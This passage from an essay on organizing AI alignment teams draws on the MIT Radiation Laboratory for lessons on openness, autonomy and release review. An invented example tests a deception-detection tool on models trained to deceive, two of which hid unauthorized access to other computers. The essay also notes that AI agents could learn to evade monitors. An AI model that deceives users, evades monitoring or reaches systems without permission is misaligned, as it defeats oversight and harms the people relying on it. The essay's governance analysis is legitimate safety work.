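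The habit is safe when the work can stop if its leader leaves. An unusual approach to interpretability might reasonably end when its inventor takes another job. But someone must always investigate incidents, protect the weights and check new models, even if no brilliant researcher wants to, so those duties need permanent posts. Srinivasan and colleagues' finding about named safety leads suggests the same, at least for teams of AI agents.

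### Openness and the circle of friends

The Rad Lab's openness about research would carry over to an alignment organization, though without open access to everything. O'Neal's work at the Rad Lab is concrete evidence of its value, since he built a directional coupler the night after he heard Hans Bethe's lecture. Hatz also reports two arguments for openness that draw on the Manhattan Project's era. Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the project's security, and concluded that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations. If secrecy harms discussion and ideas leak anyway, staff should at least be able to read one another's results and objections.

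But some of an alignment organization's secrets are easier to misuse than a radar drawing. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on rented computers, whereas someone with a radar drawing still needed a factory. AI agents that can read all the staff's documents might also learn how to avoid the organization's monitors. The Rad Lab's separate countermeasures group is a precedent for restricting a few subjects and leaving the rest open.

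Openness also helps less when everyone already agrees. If the friends who staffed the early Rad Lab shared a mistaken idea about a receiver, they would eventually discover the mistake when the screen stayed blank. Alignment researchers who share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous model looks like may design all their tests around it. Suppose three reviewers each overlook a certain fault 20 percent of the time. All three will overlook it less than 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they think exactly alike.

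OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* accepts that no single organization can ensure that artificial general intelligence is safe and benefits everyone. It announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute set up for alignment research. The institute has announced the fund's first 60 grants and total support of £27 million. More groups will help only if they think differently and can see enough detail to disagree. A company that wants the benefits of the Rad Lab's openness therefore has to extend some of that openness to outsiders.

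### Autonomy from the parent body

The Rad Lab's independence would be the hardest habit for a company's alignment team to copy. Guerlac wrote of the laboratory's "militantly defended autonomy" from NDRC and MIT. Hackaday quotes DuBridge as saying that non-scientific control increased in the last year or two, but too late to frustrate anything important. Independence probably saved the laboratory time, though Britain's radar laboratory did well under civil service rules.

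It was also easy for MIT and the government to allow, because MIT did not sell radar and the government wanted working equipment as much as the scientists did. An AI company, however, sells the models that its alignment team may criticize, and it owns the compute the team needs.

PARC shows how a commercial laboratory can gain independence and then lose it. According to Roschelle, it benefited for many years from the inattention of Xerox's headquarters in New York. When headquarters later took more interest, PARC's managers had to protect the researchers' freedom while keeping the company satisfied. An alignment team can't rely on inattention, because it needs the company's newest models and needs the company's leaders to hear its warnings.

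Leaving the company would not guarantee independence either. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that bodies funded by industry tend toward consensus. It proposes an independent research body, located away from political capitals, with an endowment that the funder cannot take back.

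An endowment would pay for researchers more easily than for compute. A $1 billion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would provide $40 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's upper estimate of the cost of training GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, is $200 million, or five years of that income. The fund also could not make a company share an unreleased model.

The Rad Lab's autonomy therefore carries over to a company team only if written rules replace MIT's restraint. Those rules would need to give the team a share of the company's current compute, rather than a fixed amount like the Superalignment pledge, and the right to take its findings to the board and to approved outside evaluators. Almost any organization could adopt a smaller part of the habit, which is to have a separate office handle business and government relations. Wagen describes how Bush did this for NDRC's divisions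 so that research managers did not have to worry about contracts.

### Saying yes and saying no

Having the director approve requests and the deputy refuse them fails the test at the start, because the main evidence that the Rad Lab worked this way comes from a joke. A busy director may still want a deputy who can give final answers, but that is ordinary good management and doesn't depend on the Rad Lab's example.

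Wheeler Loomis's way of refusing requests would also be wrong for a model release. He rationed people and answered to DuBridge, but someone who can stop a release must be independent of the people who want it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of leading AI companies with the US president, who alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. An AI model would cause harm less directly, through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions. Some members of Congress want the first use of nuclear weapons to require a decision by more than one person, as some other nuclear powers already do.

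Two proposals would give outsiders a larger part in such decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a plan for federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to help assess which models count as frontier AI. The centers don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The government would make the final decision.

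*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government already does with weapons contractors. The examiners could see important decisions as companies made them, whereas outside researchers now usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

Independent people can also be wrong to refuse. The Navy turned down Gerald Tape's relay radar and then asked for such a system in 1944. Reviewers who are blamed for accidents but not for delays have a reason to refuse too often. All reviewers should have to answer by a deadline and give their reasons, and everyone should know who can overrule them.

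### An invented example

In this invented example, an alignment team inside an AI company has grown from 30 people to 300. At the Rad Lab's average rate, this would take about 27 months.

The team has 1,000 processors and requests for 1,500. Its monitoring program has requested 700 to develop a tool that detects deception from a model's internal activations, and expects results within weeks. Its oversight program has requested 600 to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do, which will take at least three years. The other 200 are needed to test a new model that the company wants to release in six weeks.

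A group of 300 people needs a committee for this, though thirty could have argued about it in one room. At the Rad Lab's final ratio of one member for every 59 scientists and engineers, the committee would have five members. This team chooses seven to cover more of the research.

The director sets aside 200 processors for the release tests before the committee meets, because both program heads would gain if the tests were smaller. The committee gives 450 of the remaining 800 to monitoring and 250 to oversight, and keeps 100 in reserve. It promises not to cut oversight's share for six months, because urgent projects could otherwise keep taking processors from long-term research. The programs choose their own methods. Allocating the 800 processors suits a committee because its members understand the research and can correct most of their mistakes at a later meeting.

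Three weeks later, the monitoring group thinks its tool is ready, and the product managers want to rely on it for the release. A different group trains 40 copies of the model to deceive users in various ways. The tool catches 34 of them, or 85 percent. The committee can reasonably call this good research progress, but the six misses matter more for the release. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a tool that misses 7 percent of such models would still catch all 40 about one time in twenty. Deception that arises by accident may also be harder to detect than deception trained in deliberately.

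The committee should not make the release decision, because the head of monitoring wants the tool to succeed and the director needs the company's goodwill to get compute next year. The company has given three reviewers the power to refuse a release. They report to the board, one comes from outside the company, and none works on its products. Before the tests began, they wrote down what evidence they would need. Any member of the team can talk to them without permission, and they must answer within ten days. Only the board can overrule them, and it must give its reasons in writing.

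| Decision | Who decides | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing people and compute between programs | Steering committee | Usually, within weeks or months |
| Choosing methods for ordinary experiments | Research group | Yes |
| Running an experiment that could harm outsiders | Research group proposes, reviewers can refuse | Not always |
| Letting the company's own staff use a new model | Company leaders propose, reviewers can refuse | They can withdraw the model but not undo any harm |
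| Selling access to a model | Company leaders propose, reviewers can refuse | They can withdraw the model but not undo any harm |
| Publishing a model's weights | Company leaders propose, reviewers can refuse | No |

The reviewers refuse the release because two of the six models that the tool missed had hidden unauthorized access to other computers. The committee meets the next day and gives the 100 reserve processors to monitoring, leaving oversight's share unchanged. Four weeks later, the improved tool is tested on 40 new models, because its designers have already studied the old ones. It catches 39. The reviewers then allow a limited release in which a person must approve anything the model does on a customer's systems.

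The delay costs the company four weeks of sales, and some customers go to a competitor that has no independent reviewers. If this happens often, the board will come under pressure to overrule the reviewers or take away their power. The team's steering committee can't prevent that, but a law requiring independent review at every company would remove much of the competitor's advantage.
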